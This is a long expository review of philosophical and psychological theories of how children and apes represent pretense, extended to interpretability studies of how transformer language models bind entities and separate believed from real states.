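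Leslie's side replied that Moe's story tests whether children can make a particular inference, not whether they have the concept of pretending. German and Leslie (2001), in *Children's inferences from ‘knowing’ to ‘pretending’ and ‘believing’*, studied how well children can infer facts about one mental state from facts about another. To answer correctly about Moe, a child must infer from his ignorance of kangaroos that he cannot be pretending to be one. She might use PRETEND every day without having learned that connection. Lillard reports that German and Leslie, like several other researchers, also objected that the story gives Moe no sensible reason to hop, so children may supply one and decide that he wants to be a kangaroo after all.

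Friedman and Leslie add that a child can have the concept PRETEND without knowing that pretending is a mental state. The child only has to represent pretending as pretending. Stich and Tarzia compare this to a child's concept of a cow. Cows are vertebrates, but a child can recognize them without knowing anything about spines. This reply is reasonable, so Lillard's results do not refute Leslie's theory. But it leaves the theory with few predictions about what children will say, and it leaves open what a two-year-old with the concept knows that one without it does not.

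### Drawing with charcoal

Friedman and Leslie then argued that the behavioral account fails on its own terms, partly because it is too broad. Suppose Sally's mother draws with charcoal, and Sally notices that she is using it like a crayon. Sally could then think that her mother's movements would be right if the charcoal were a crayon, so on Nichols and Stich's account she should conclude that her mother is pretending. Almost anything people do resembles something else they might be doing, so on this account children should see pretense everywhere. Friedman and Leslie know of no evidence that they do.

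The same problem arises when people make mistakes. Someone who bites a wax candle because she takes it for an apple acts as would be appropriate if it were an apple, but she isn't pretending. Still, some evidence supports the behavioral account here. Josef Perner and his colleagues found that three-year-olds tended to say that a person who wrongly believed there was a rabbit in a cage, and acted accordingly, was "pretending" that there was one (described in Rakoczy, Tomasello and Striano, 2004). So young children sometimes confuse pretense with error, though this is very different from confusing it with drawing.

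In their own study, *Young Children Know That Trying Is Not Pretending*, Rakoczy and colleagues showed children aged 26 and 36 months pairs of actions that looked alike, except that the adult showed signs of effort in one and was playful in the other. After watching her try, the three-year-olds performed the real action or tried to. After watching her pretend, they only pretended. Two-year-olds did the same to some degree. Rakoczy and colleagues concluded that children understand pretending as *intentionally* acting as if something were so. Friedman and Leslie thought this definition was still too broad, because a man who puts up his umbrella in the rain is intentionally acting as if it were raining but is not pretending.

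Friedman and Leslie also objected that the behavioral account leaves out real cases of pretense, such as the child who says "vroom" while pushing a pencil, since nobody treats a real car that way. They thought the sound was especially hard to explain. The child makes the noise herself, but in the game the car makes it. An observer who only describes her behavior can attribute the noise only to her, and so misses what she is pretending. An observer with the concept PRETEND can represent her as pretending that the noise comes from the car.

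Devitt (2006) gives another example in *Some Problems with a Behavioristic account of Early Group Pretense*. A mother picks up a banana, asks whether she is speaking to the zoo, and orders an elephant. She has not dialed a number, and nobody could order an elephant like this on a real telephone. Yet her child will probably laugh and ask for some monkeys too. Much of the fun of pretending comes from doing things that would be inappropriate if the premise were true.

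Friedman and Leslie also argued that quarantine is not enough, because the workspace only prevents Sally from believing that the banana is a telephone. If she thinks only that her mother is acting in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone, she could still conclude that people should *use* bananas as telephones, just as she learns by watching that people use charcoal for drawing. She needs some way to recognize that her mother's behavior doesn't show how bananas are normally used.

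When people pretend, they smile, exaggerate their movements and stop a cup before it reaches their lips. On Leslie's theory, these cues help a child guess that somebody is pretending. But Friedman and Leslie pointed out that the cues make the action less like what would be appropriate if the premise were true, so they count against pretense on Nichols and Stich's formula.

### The pretense game

Stich and Tarzia accepted nearly all of these objections to Nichols and Stich's account, but not the conclusion that children need PRETEND. They describe pretending as a kind of game, an idea they credit to the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, and compare it to a simpler game. A player chooses a video on a large television and imitates it with whatever is available. If the video shows Fred Astaire tap-dancing with a top hat and stick, she may shuffle about in a paper hat with a broom handle. Her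 imitation does not have to be accurate, but it must resemble the video in ways that people notice. Anyone who can see the screen can understand what she is doing without thinking about her mind.

In pretense, the Possible World Box takes the place of the television, and the pretender imitates the events it describes. She does not need to know that she has a workspace or that she is imagining anything.

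An observer cannot see into the pretender's workspace, so she has to build a matching description in her own. Sometimes the pretender announces the premise. Otherwise, Stich and Tarzia propose, smiles and exaggerated gestures alert her that somebody is playing the game. If Daddy says loudly that he is *so* sleepy and gives an enormous yawn, a child's mind tries out the premise that Daddy is very sleepy. She then notices that his behavior resembles that of the sleepy Daddy in her workspace, and she can join in by kissing him good night or bringing him a pillow. None of this requires her to attribute a mental state to him.

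This theory deals with both of Friedman and Leslie's complaints. Sally's mother draws with charcoal without the special smiles and gestures, so Sally does not look for a premise. The pencil and the "vroom" resemble a noisy car going by, so a child who tries the premise that a car is going by will understand them. Friedman and Leslie had already rejected a reviewer's similar proposal, that pretenders bring about the events that would occur if the premise were true. They objected that the observer would still attribute the sound to the person and not to the car. A good answer for Stich and Tarzia is that the car makes the sound in the observer's own workspace. She can hear her friend saying "vroom" and match it to the noise of the imaginary car.

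The theory is less convincing about how the child starts pretending. She has to take a smile or an odd tone of voice as a sign of the game, but people smile for many other reasons. Friedman and Leslie had warned that a behavioral theory that adds the idea that the other person is not serious brings back an attitude concept under another name. Stich and Tarzia can reply that the cues might set the child's mind searching for a premise without her classifying anybody as unserious. But they do not explain in detail how the search finds the right premise. This is easy when the other person talks loudly about being sleepy, but it would be harder with a silent gesture.

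### What a concept explains

Stich and Tarzia also argue that Leslie's theory leaves the most important facts about pretense unexplained. A mother who picks up a banana could hold it to her ear and say hello, point it at her daughter and say "Bang! Bang!", or slide it along the table saying "zoom, zoom". Only the first suits pretending that the banana is a telephone. Friedman and Leslie hold that children produce and recognize such behavior because they have the concept PRETEND, but they do not explain how having it enables the mother to choose the right action or the child to understand what each action means. Calling the concept innate explains how children come to have it, but not how they use it. Stich and Tarzia call the idea that merely having a concept explains a complex set of abilities "concept magic", though they doubt that any serious cognitive scientist would openly endorse it.

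The complaint is stronger about recognizing pretense than about producing it. Friedman and Leslie say that the child uses *I pretend this banana "it is a telephone"* partly as a high-level command to the system that plans actions. They do not say how that system works out what to do, but Leslie's 1987 model already let the child draw on general knowledge inside the quotation marks, so she could use what she knows about telephones to work out that she should hold the banana to her ear. For recognition, Friedman and Leslie reply that the child uses cues and guesses to form and test hypotheses about what somebody is pretending. They leave it to experiments to settle which cues she uses and which of them are innate. PRETEND lets her form a hypothesis but does not give her the right one. Stich and Tarzia's theory has much the same gap in explaining how the child finds a premise.

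Stich and Tarzia compare only the current versions of the theories, and allow that Leslie's supporters could improve theirs, perhaps by borrowing from the pretense game. Leslie's co-author Ori Friedman had already conceded some points in a 2013 chapter, which they quote. The argument that pretending is a mental state relied on a similarity between "pretend" and verbs such as "believe", but Friedman noted that "say", "sing" and "write" also relate a person to a content but do not name mental states. He also noted that pretending requires behavior, unlike believing or wanting. Someone quietly reading a book may be imagining juice in a cup, but is not pretending that the cup contains juice.

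If pretending is an activity, the concept of it need not be a concept of a mental state, and there is one less reason to accept Leslie's claim that pretense is an early form of theory of mind. The child might still have a concept of pretending and apply it to an activity she recognizes partly by how it is done. The two sides would then be much closer than their terms suggest, though they would still disagree about whether the concept is innate and whether a child needs it to play.

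### Infants

Leslie's argument depends on timing, so very early recognition of pretense would support it. In a 2007 experiment by Onishi, Renée Baillargeon and Leslie, 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor "drank" from the wrong cup. They are among the youngest children to show signs of recognizing pretense, and Friedman and Leslie cite the result as evidence that children recognize pretense as early as they produce it. But an infant would look just as long if she represented that the actor was *pretending* the other cup was full, or if her own workspace contained a full cup and the actor's behavior did not fit.

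The infant evidence could even weaken the argument from timing. Friedman and Leslie allow that children might recognize pretense before they can produce it, because acting out a pretense also requires planning. That gap would not contradict Leslie's theory, but it would mean that the two abilities need not appear together, and a single concept was supposed to explain why they do.

### Kanzi and the missing juice

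Devitt used apes' apparent failure to pretend as evidence for Leslie's view. She argued that apes seem to have beliefs and desires, so if they do not pretend, pretending may require concepts that they lack. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Bastos and Krupenye reports that the bonobo Kanzi could keep track of imaginary "juice", which makes it less certain that apes do not pretend.

According to Particle.news' *Bonobo Kanzi Shown to Track Pretend Objects in Rigorous Science Study*, Kanzi located imaginary juice and grapes on about 68% to 69% of the critical trials, which was better than chance, and he received no rewards on those trials. Given a choice between a cup of real juice and a cup into which somebody had only pretended to pour, he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time, so it is unlikely that he simply believed there was juice in the pretend cup. The researchers also varied the order and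 side of their actions, so a habit of choosing one side cannot explain his success. These figures come from a news summary and describe one animal.

Bastos and Krupenye interpret the result in terms of *secondary representations*, which let a mind represent something other than the situation in front of it. They say these representations also support attributing mental states, but representing imaginary juice is not the same as representing that a person is pretending. Perner, whose work Jarrold and colleagues discuss, had drawn this distinction for children. He thought a two-year-old can model an imaginary situation but cannot represent somebody else's model as a model until about four. Kanzi's choices require only a model of where the juice would be, so they fit Stich and Tarzia's theory. They don't show that Leslie's is wrong, since an ape might also have something like PRETEND.

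Apes' abilities may also be broader than the experiment showed. The animal cognition researcher Antonio Osuna Mascaró told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that observers had for years described chimpanzees and bonobos playing with invisible cubes or treating sticks like dolls. If those anecdotes are accurate, some apes also invent pretenses, which Kanzi did not do in the experiment. But an ape carrying a stick, like an infant playing with a toy car, may not be pretending that it is anything. The result is also limited because Kanzi had lived closely with people and learned to communicate through symbols. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that he died in March 2025, aged 44, and that researchers hope to study other apes, including some without his training. To bear directly on PRETEND, an experiment would have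 to test whether an ape or an infant can distinguish someone who pretends that a cup is full from someone who mistakenly believes it is.

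## 2011 to 2020: does pretense need an attitude of its own?

Stich and Tarzia adopted the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's idea that pretending is a kind of game, but they kept the Possible World Box. His main claim, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, was that the box is unnecessary because ordinary beliefs and desires can do everything it was meant to do. He called this the single-attitude theory. An attitude is the stance a mind takes toward some content, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. Most theorists thought that imagining was a further attitude, and in 2006 the philosophers Schroeder and Matheson had offered that idea "a final seal of approval".

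### The tea party without a workspace

In Leslie's tea party experiment, a child watches an experimenter pretend to fill two empty cups and turn the green one upside down, then says which cup is empty. Langland-Hassan lists the thoughts she needs. She sees the experimenter set out the cups with knowing looks and exaggerated movements, concludes that he is starting a game in which people act as they would at a tea party, and wants to play. When he acts as if he were pouring, she infers that if he had poured tea into the cups, both would now be full, and that she should act as if they were.

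Then he upturns the green cup. She knows that liquid falls out of upturned cups and that full cups stay full if nobody moves them. She infers that if he had filled both cups and turned the green one over, the green one would be empty and the other full. She wants to play, so she decides to act as if this were so and points to the green cup. Here, acting as if something were true means acting in ways that would be appropriate if it were. People do this whenever they act on their beliefs, so the term does not presuppose pretending.

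Nichols and Stich wanted a theory to explain how players find a premise, draw inferences from it, embellish it, act on it and keep it apart from their beliefs. On the single-attitude theory, the child finds the premise by noticing that the experimenter has an odd manner and is behaving in a way that would suit a tea party. She has learned from experience that this combination is an invitation to join in, just as she might learn the rules of kickball.

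Someone pretending to have a tea party makes inferences like those she would make at a real one because she uses the same beliefs in both cases. Someone told to pretend that Bob was in New York on Monday and in London on Tuesday will assume that he flew, because she believes that people who travel that far that fast usually fly. Nichols and Stich needed the two boxes to share a code so that one inference mechanism could work on both. A theory with only one box doesn't need that assumption.

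According to Langland-Hassan, a player who wants a tornado to strike the tea party asks herself what would happen if one did, and answers from what she knows about tornadoes. He therefore sees no need for a Script Elaborator. His account explains what the player does with the tornado, but not why she thought of one. He attributes that choice to her desires and interests, an explanation hardly more detailed than the one he rejects.

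He explains action much as Nichols and Stich do, by a real desire to behave in certain ways, but in his account the beliefs that guide the behavior don't come from a workspace.

### Nothing to quarantine

In Leslie's theory, the child needs quotation marks around *this cup is full*, and in Nichols and Stich's she needs a separate box for it. Langland-Hassan holds that she never has this thought at all. Instead, she believes that the cup *would* be full if somebody had poured tea into it, and that she should act as if it is full. Both beliefs are true and consistent with her belief that the cup is empty, so the mind needs no mechanism to keep them apart from her other beliefs. The same account explains the upturned cup, which she both believes and pretends is empty. She believes that it is empty and that she should act as if it is.

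He argues that the grammar of "pretends that" doesn't show that someone pretending that a cup is full must think "the cup is full". Bob can insinuate that the governor is a crook while believing that the governor is honest, and nobody concludes that Bob's mind has an "insinuation box" containing *the governor is a crook*. Bob just wants his listener to believe it.

The child must still handle some content without accepting it. *If you had poured tea, the cup would be full* contains a clause about a full cup, and a child who forgot the "if" would falsely believe that the cup is full. But people can believe a complex proposition without believing its parts, as when someone believes that it is not raining. Any theory of belief has to allow for this, so on the single-attitude theory quarantine requires only the ability to understand "not", "if" and "as if". This resembles Cosmides and Tooby's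 source tags, except that the tag is part of what the person believes. Contagion could then be a kind of forgetting, as when a reader remembers a claim but not that it came from a novel.

The child also has to remember what has happened in the game. If the players have been acting as if the cups had lids, the upturned cup is still full in the game, and Langland-Hassan grants that keeping track of such things is "not a trivial cognitive feat". When the child works out what turning the cup over would do, she must also ignore her knowledge that it is really empty. Nichols and Stich gave this job to the UpDater. The single-attitude theory removes the box but still needs some way of choosing which beliefs are relevant.

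### Where the conditional beliefs come from

The theory depends on beliefs about what would happen if something were so, and many philosophers think people get such beliefs by imagining. On this view, a person imagines that *p* is true, sees what else then seems likely, and comes to believe that those other things would be true if *p* were. If that is right, the single-attitude theory relies on imagining, which it was meant to replace.

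Langland-Hassan answers with a dilemma. Putting *p* in a workspace leads to a conclusion only if the person already has beliefs about what generally happens in situations like *p*. If she has them, she can reason from them directly and doesn't need the workspace, and if she lacks them, the workspace doesn't help because nothing follows from *p*. In *Explaining Imagination* (2020), Langland-Hassan gives the example of a wild boar entering a college lecture. A person who wonders what would happen recalls that boars are dangerous, that dangerous animals frighten students, that frightened people scream, and that students photograph unusual events. She can conclude that if a boar came in, the students would scream and reach for their phones, without representing that a boar *is* in the room.

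Logic has a parallel. Logicians can prove "if *p*, then *q*" by temporarily assuming *p* and deriving *q* from it, or by deriving the whole conditional from general principles without assuming *p*. In standard systems of logic, both methods prove the same conditionals. Everyday reasoning is looser than proof, but the comparison suggests that we can't tell from people's conclusions alone which method they used.

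The dilemma is less convincing where a person discovers a consequence without having any general belief about it. In Gordon and Goldman's simulation theory, for example, Stich predicts what someone would do about a burglar by using his own decision-making system, without any beliefs about how people behave. Langland-Hassan considers whether such abilities contribute to hypothetical reasoning, and replies that they could be connected to the Belief Box just as well as to a workspace. But the Belief Box would contain at most thoughts about what would happen *if* there were a burglar, and a system that reacts to the thought *there is a burglar* might not react to those. This is the best reason to think that a mind sometimes has to represent the false premise itself.

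The children's ages are also a problem. To support the claim that young children reason about what would have happened, he cites a review by Harris of studies with three- and four-year-olds, but the children at Leslie's tea party were mostly younger. Nichols and Stich's theory also requires children that young to have conditional beliefs, so this problem doesn't favor their theory over his. He relies on these beliefs less in the book, arguing that simple games don't require them.

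### Lions, hands and recipes

In one of these simple games, five-year-old Sally crawls about roaring and clawing the air. Langland-Hassan says that she needs to know a few things about lions and to want to make herself noticeably like one. She doesn't need to think *I am a lion*, or to work out what she would do if she were one. It doesn't occur to her that if she were a lion, her parents could hardly be her parents. She may say "I am a lion!", aloud or in her head, but a person can say a sentence without believing or imagining what it means, for example when reading a dubious political manifesto aloud.

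By the book's definition, a person begins to pretend when she intentionally makes one thing like another while believing that it is not the other thing and will not become it. She can pretend something true, but only as part of a larger game that includes something she disbelieves. For example, a child can pretend that an empty cup is empty because she is also pretending to be at a tea party, but a person waving her hand in the air cannot pretend only that she has a hand.

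Langland-Hassan extends the theory from pretense to imagination in general. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake among its ingredients. An explanation of imagination should likewise build it out of other states. Regret, for example, is roughly a belief that something happened, a wish that it had not and a bad feeling about it, so it needs no box of its own. The states that make up imagining vary with the occasion. When a shoe salesman daydreams about being rich and famous, his imagining may consist of desires. In a game or in hypothetical reasoning, imagining may consist of beliefs.

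This lets him answer a familiar argument that imagining cannot be believing, because someone who believed that a mud pie was delicious would eat it. The argument shows only that imagining that the pie is delicious is not the same as believing that it is delicious. The imagining could still be a different belief, about how to treat the mud as a pie in the game, and that belief would not lead anyone to eat mud.

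### What is true in the story

People reading a novel seem to imagine a great deal without pretending to do anything. *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (Chasid, 2025) summarizes how the book accounts for this. When someone reads a novel in which Bernie Sanders is president and imagines that he is, they simply judge that *in the novel* Sanders is president, which is an ordinary, true belief. Readers use conditional reasoning to work out what the text leaves unsaid. When the text does not settle something at all, they decide how to fill the gap, and the imagining is a decision.

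Beliefs about a story may seem too detached to explain immersion in a book or film, since an absorbed reader seems to think about the characters, not about a novel. *Commentary by Jonathan Gilmore on Explaining Imagination*, part of a 2021 online symposium on the book, restates the reply to this objection. A person can imagine that something is so while reading one story and imagine the opposite while reading another, without any sense of contradiction. On this view, each imagining must already include a reference to its own story. If so, a separate attitude of imagining would put the reader in no more direct contact with the events than a belief about the story does. The argument is not conclusive, since a mind could instead keep each story in its own workspace. Still, a reader need not be aware of the words "in the story". Langland-Hassan points out that people act on many beliefs without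 noticing them, as when they drive to work without thinking about the route.

Emotion is harder to explain. On Langland-Hassan's account, if fear or sorrow comes from combining beliefs with desires, a filmgoer is dismayed because she believes that *in the film* a man is about to die, and wants him, in the film, to live. He adds that the norms of engaging with fiction call for feelings like those we would have about similar real events. Chasid objects that beliefs about what is true *according to* something do not usually move us, and that a norm cannot explain why they should move us here.

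Chasid builds his main argument on people who watch a film twice. In *The Game*, Nicholas Van Orton appears to shoot his brother dead by mistake and then to be about to kill himself, but the film later reveals that the brother is alive. A viewer who has seen it before believes that nobody dies in the story, yet she can feel the same dismay again. Chasid argues that this dismay can't come just from believing that the film is presenting the brother as dead at this point and wishing that it were not. Cutting the scene would satisfy that wish, but her dismay is relieved by the later discovery that he is alive. He concludes that she is imagining the death, and that this imagining can cause emotion as belief does but is not belief.

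This is a good objection to the view that feelings about fiction follow from beliefs about the whole plot, but it is less clear that it calls for a separate attitude. People can feel tense watching a documentary about Apollo 13 although they know that the astronauts got home. The events were real, and the viewers have true beliefs about both the danger and the outcome. They may be attending to the danger, and the second-time viewer of *The Game* may be attending to what the film is showing her. Chasid could say that the documentary's viewers are imagining too. Then the example favors neither side, and both need to explain why knowing the ending does not calm people.

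### Thoughts that serve no purpose

Chasid also describes imaginings that come unbidden. You might imagine that two dice are chatting, or that a week in Fiji is only five days long. You are not playing a game or following a story, and you probably don't want dice to chat. That leaves a judgment that chatting dice are possible, but if asked, you might well say they are impossible. The thought is also unlike a judgment because you don't look for evidence for it, and it creates no tension with what you know about dice.

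Langland-Hassan could extend his account of Sally's inner speech and treat the dice as a sentence or image that passes through the mind without any attitude toward it. This would be plausible for many idle thoughts. But Chasid adds that such thoughts can affect a person's mood, and that someone who imagines invisible creatures around her may feel something like fear. A sentence should not frighten her if she has no attitude toward it.

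Chasid aims most of his criticism at the general theory of imagination. He says that "local" reductions, including those of pretense and conditional reasoning, are appealing and deserve further study. So one could accept that a child at a pretend tea party needs only beliefs and desires, and still think that daydreaming and watching films involve something more.

### What could decide the question

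The tea party cannot decide between the two theories, because both predict that the child will point to the green cup. Brain measurements showing that she is thinking about fullness would not help either, since even on the single-attitude theory she needs that concept to think *I should act as if this cup is full*. The single-attitude theory is simpler, and Langland-Hassan notes that defenders of a workspace must also accept every belief and desire he uses. But he acknowledges that evolution may have produced a redundant mind, and that evidence of one ability surviving without another could show that it did.

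A counterexample to the single-attitude theory would be someone who reasons well about what would happen if things were different, wants to play, and recognizes that a game is under way, but still cannot pretend. The autistic children who did well with "All pigs can fly" are not a clear counterexample. Autistic children tend to pretend little, but these children may not have wanted to play, or may have missed the smiles and gestures that begin a game. On this theory, pretending requires both wanting to play and recognizing the game.

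Researchers could also test this with emotion, by adapting Harris and colleagues' experiment with the empty box. They could tell one group of children a story about a monster in the box and ask them to imagine it, and have another group learn the same story as a set of facts to remember. Both groups would believe that, in the story, there is a monster in the box. If the first group was much more afraid, beliefs about the story could not fully explain their fear, provided that both groups wanted the same things and thought about the monster equally often. The second condition would be hard to meet, because asking children to imagine a monster also gets them to think about it.

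## 2023 to 2026: what each model would look like inside a transformer

Researchers can record a language model's activations while it processes a text, change some of them, and let it continue. This brings them closer to seeing how the model stores pretend tea than psychologists can get with a child, whose mind they cannot look inside. Neither Leslie nor Nichols and Stich wrote about language models, and there seems to be no published attempt to turn their theories into predictions about a transformer's activations. The predictions below are therefore extrapolations, and defenders of these theories could dispute the details.

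They rely on two methods. Probes, including truth probes, can show that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. In an interchange intervention, researchers test whether the model uses it by running the model on two texts, copying chosen activations from one run into the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on something in the copied activations.

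### One tea party, four designs

Suppose that a model reads this text: "A green cup and a red cup stand empty on a table. Ann pretends to fill them both with tea. Then she turns the green cup upside down." The model then has to complete sentences that begin "In Ann's game" or "In reality". The green cup is a poor test, because it is empty either way. The red cup is full in the game and empty in reality. The table under the green cup is wet in the game and dry in reality, but the text never mentions a spill, so the model has to infer it from what it learned about liquids in training.

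If Leslie's theory were true of the model, its activations would contain an ordinary representation, *the red cup is empty*, and a marked one, *Ann pretends of the red cup "it is full"*. The model would use the same concept of fullness for pretend and real cases, so a probe trained only on real cases should detect it here, and another probe should detect the mark. Removing only the mark should make the model say that the red cup is really full. The marked representation also includes the pretender. Suppose that Ben, at the same table, pretends that the red cup holds sand. Swapping the activations that represent the two players should make the model say that Ann is pretending about sand. If the model infers that the pretend tea has made the table wet, that wetness should have the same mark as the tea.

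If a transformer had a Possible World Box, it would represent the pretend tea in a part of its activations that it uses for the game and not for questions about the real table, with nothing marking the tea as pretend. Copying this part from a story in which Ann pretends to fill the cups with sand should change the model's answers about the game but not its answers about reality. The UpDater would add knowledge about liquids to this part but leave out the fact that the red cup is really empty, so a probe should find that fact only elsewhere in the activations. In Nichols and Stich's theory, the same inference mechanism works on both the Possible World Box and the Belief Box. The parts of the model that infer that real tea wets a table should therefore do the same for pretend tea, and disabling them should disrupt both inferences.

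On Langland-Hassan's single-attitude theory, the model would represent only facts, including some about the game, such as *in Ann's game, the red cup is full*. A truth probe should class that statement as true, and *the red cup is full* as false, at every stage of processing. The model should also process "in Ann's game" the same way it processes qualifiers such as "yesterday" or "in Paris" in other true statements. If researchers disabled whatever keeps yesterday's facts apart from today's, the model should also mix up what is true in the game with what is actually true.

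The remaining design is the literal version of on-line simulation that Nichols and Stich criticized, in which the pretender adds the premise to their beliefs. A model with this design would process pretend pouring just as it processes real pouring. Copying in activations from a story in which Ann really fills the cups should make no difference, and a truth probe should classify *the red cup is full* as true. If asked whether the cup is really full, the model should say yes or contradict itself, and it should keep doing so after the text says the game is over.

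### What such tests could not settle

Nichols and Stich's boxes are shorthand for causal roles. Finding a subspace (a limited set of directions within the activations) that held the content of the game would not prove that the model has a Possible World Box unless researchers also showed that the subspace takes in filtered knowledge and feeds the same inference as ordinary facts. Failing to find such a subspace would not refute the theory, because states that share a causal role could lie in many layers.

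Quarantine alone cannot decide between Leslie's theory and Nichols and Stich's. If quotation marks and boxes are two notations for the same idea, as Stich and Tarzia claim, then a model that never outputs that the red cup is really full fits both theories. Only evidence about where they differ could help, mainly whether the representation includes a pretender and whether the pretense leaves out the cup's real emptiness.

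A transformer has to separate fact from pretense within its weights and within its context, because each contains both. In the tea-party text, the context establishes both that the red cup is really empty and that it is full in the game, and only the knowledge about liquids comes from the weights. The weights also hold a lot of fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes's address.

### Tags for what belongs together

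On any of these designs, the model must connect "full" with the red cup and not with some other object. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models do this. One of their texts places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both members. The activation for a country is then

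*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

where *f*(*a*) represents the country *a* and *b*(*k*) is the label of pair number *k*. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. LLaMA-30b's accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the labels on the people had the same effect. Swapping both sets at once should cancel out, and accuracy stayed at 97% or more. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

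The labels are also fairly general. In a version with three pairs, where guessing would give 33%, labels from a task about colored shapes produced 71% accuracy on the task about capitals, while labels from a task with short biographies produced only 47%.

Leslie's theory requires a label that the model adds to a concept without changing the concept. But a binding ID marks only which things go together. In the tea-party text, "empty" and "full" both go with the red cup, so binding alone cannot show which is real.

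Later work found that models look up a bound item in more than one way. Several studies had concluded that models find the item by its position, for example by looking in the second clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and the foods they love, and found that position works well only near the beginning and end of a long list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behavior. Models compensate with two other mechanisms, one that uses the word in the question to find its partner and one that points directly at the answer. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a simulation combining all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' predictions.

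In a long game with many props, a model could report the wrong contents for a cup because it looked up a neighboring item. An experimenter testing quarantine might mistake this error for pretense leaking into fact.

### Looking back for what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model tracks who believes what. In their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes is in one of the containers. The right answer is "unknown" if that character did not fill the container and could not see it being filled.

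The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions answered 35% of questions correctly when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 9% when it did. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 95% and 92%, and most of the reported experiments used it. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails.

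Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the labels of Bob and the bottle, along with the label "first drink". When the question is about Bob and the bottle, the model brings their labels to the end of the text. Attention finds the earlier word with matching labels, "beer", and retrieves "first drink" from it. The model then uses "first drink" to retrieve the word "beer" itself. Each of these two retrievals is a "lookback", in which attention matches a label stored beside the information with a copy of that label where the model needs the information.

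One intervention is especially convincing. In the original story, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. The researchers wrote a new story with different drinks and the order reversed, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the end of the new story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then it had already fetched the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The new story never mentions beer, so at those layers the model must have been carrying a pointer to a drink and not the drink itself.

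If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model adds another label to that sentence and later uses it to look up information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues suspect this information is Carla's label, but they could not confirm it because their stories had only two characters.

A link between a character, an object and a state resembles Leslie's formula, which links an agent, a piece of the world and some decoupled content, but it doesn't include an attitude such as pretending or believing. The same link could record that Bob *filled* the bottle with beer, and in these stories that is enough to answer the question. The characters are also ignorant rather than mistaken. Bob has no belief about the cup, so the model never has to keep a false belief apart from the facts. The researchers found a similar process in a benchmark that does include false beliefs, but they could repeat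 only some of their experiments there and call the evidence preliminary.

### Two colors for one cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses texts in which a false belief does compete with the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers used a training procedure to search for a small subspace that, when copied from one text into another, changes the model's answer to the first text's color.

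The first search covered the activations at the color words. A subspace trained only on questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in three models from different families. The part of the activations that determines the color therefore works the same way for believed and real colors.

The difference between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question. The researchers took another text, about someone's belief about a different object of a different color, and copied a small subspace from it into a question that the model would have answered with the cup's real color. In every case, the model now answered with the color Anna believed the cup to be, never the color from the other text. So the copied subspace, which Steele and colleagues call a router, contained a choice between belief and reality but no color. A matching router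 for reality had the opposite effect, and neither router could produce much of the other's effect. When the researchers deleted the belief router from a model called OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

In one of the models, a probe could tell perfectly, from the activations at a color word, whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the subspace that controls the color answer does not include this distinction, and the intervention that switches between belief and reality works at the question. The probe alone would have suggested that the model keeps something like Leslie's mark next to the content.

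The mark could still have a function. A lookback needs a label beside the stored information as well as a pointer at the question, and the frame information at the color word might be that label. Steele and colleagues think their router may be the pointer, but they have not run the test that would show it. Until someone does, the results fit marked content better than separate stores for believed and real colors, though it would be hard to rule out a store that exists only as a causal role. The results are clearly evidence against on-line simulation, because the models usually gave the real color when asked only what color the cup is, so they had not come to treat the believed color as fact.

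*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) extended the method to nine ways of introducing a situation other than present reality, including a painting, a dream, a movie, a hypothetical, a belief and "yesterday". The title refers to the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's view that language opens all such situations with one operation. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, a subspace trained on one kind of situation usually controlled the others too. It changed the answer in 79% to 92% of cases, compared with 28% to 38% for a random subspace of the same size. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the rest.

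The inclusion of "yesterday" fits poorly with Leslie's theory, because his marks belong to relations such as pretending and believing, and a statement about yesterday is an ordinary fact with a date. The single-attitude theory and Cosmides and Tooby's idea of a large family of tags predict that a model should handle both kinds of statement in the same way. But all nine kinds of text set the same task, picking one of two colors that the text has just stated, and this could explain much of the overlap. Pretend games were not among the nine.

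Steele and colleagues compared beliefs that a text states with beliefs that a model must work out from what a character saw. In models without extra training to follow instructions, a subspace trained on either kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of its full effect. If pretense works the same way, a model should represent the pretend tea that a text mentions and the wet table that it infers in the same format.

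The other result comes from Steele and colleagues, who gave a model a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Changing one subspace changed the color the model reported every time but never changed who received the object. Changing another changed the recipient every time but the reported color only 32% of the time. Researchers might therefore get a model to say that Ann's red cup is really full without changing its conclusions about the cup. The separation was less clean in a second model, and a third could not apply the rule.

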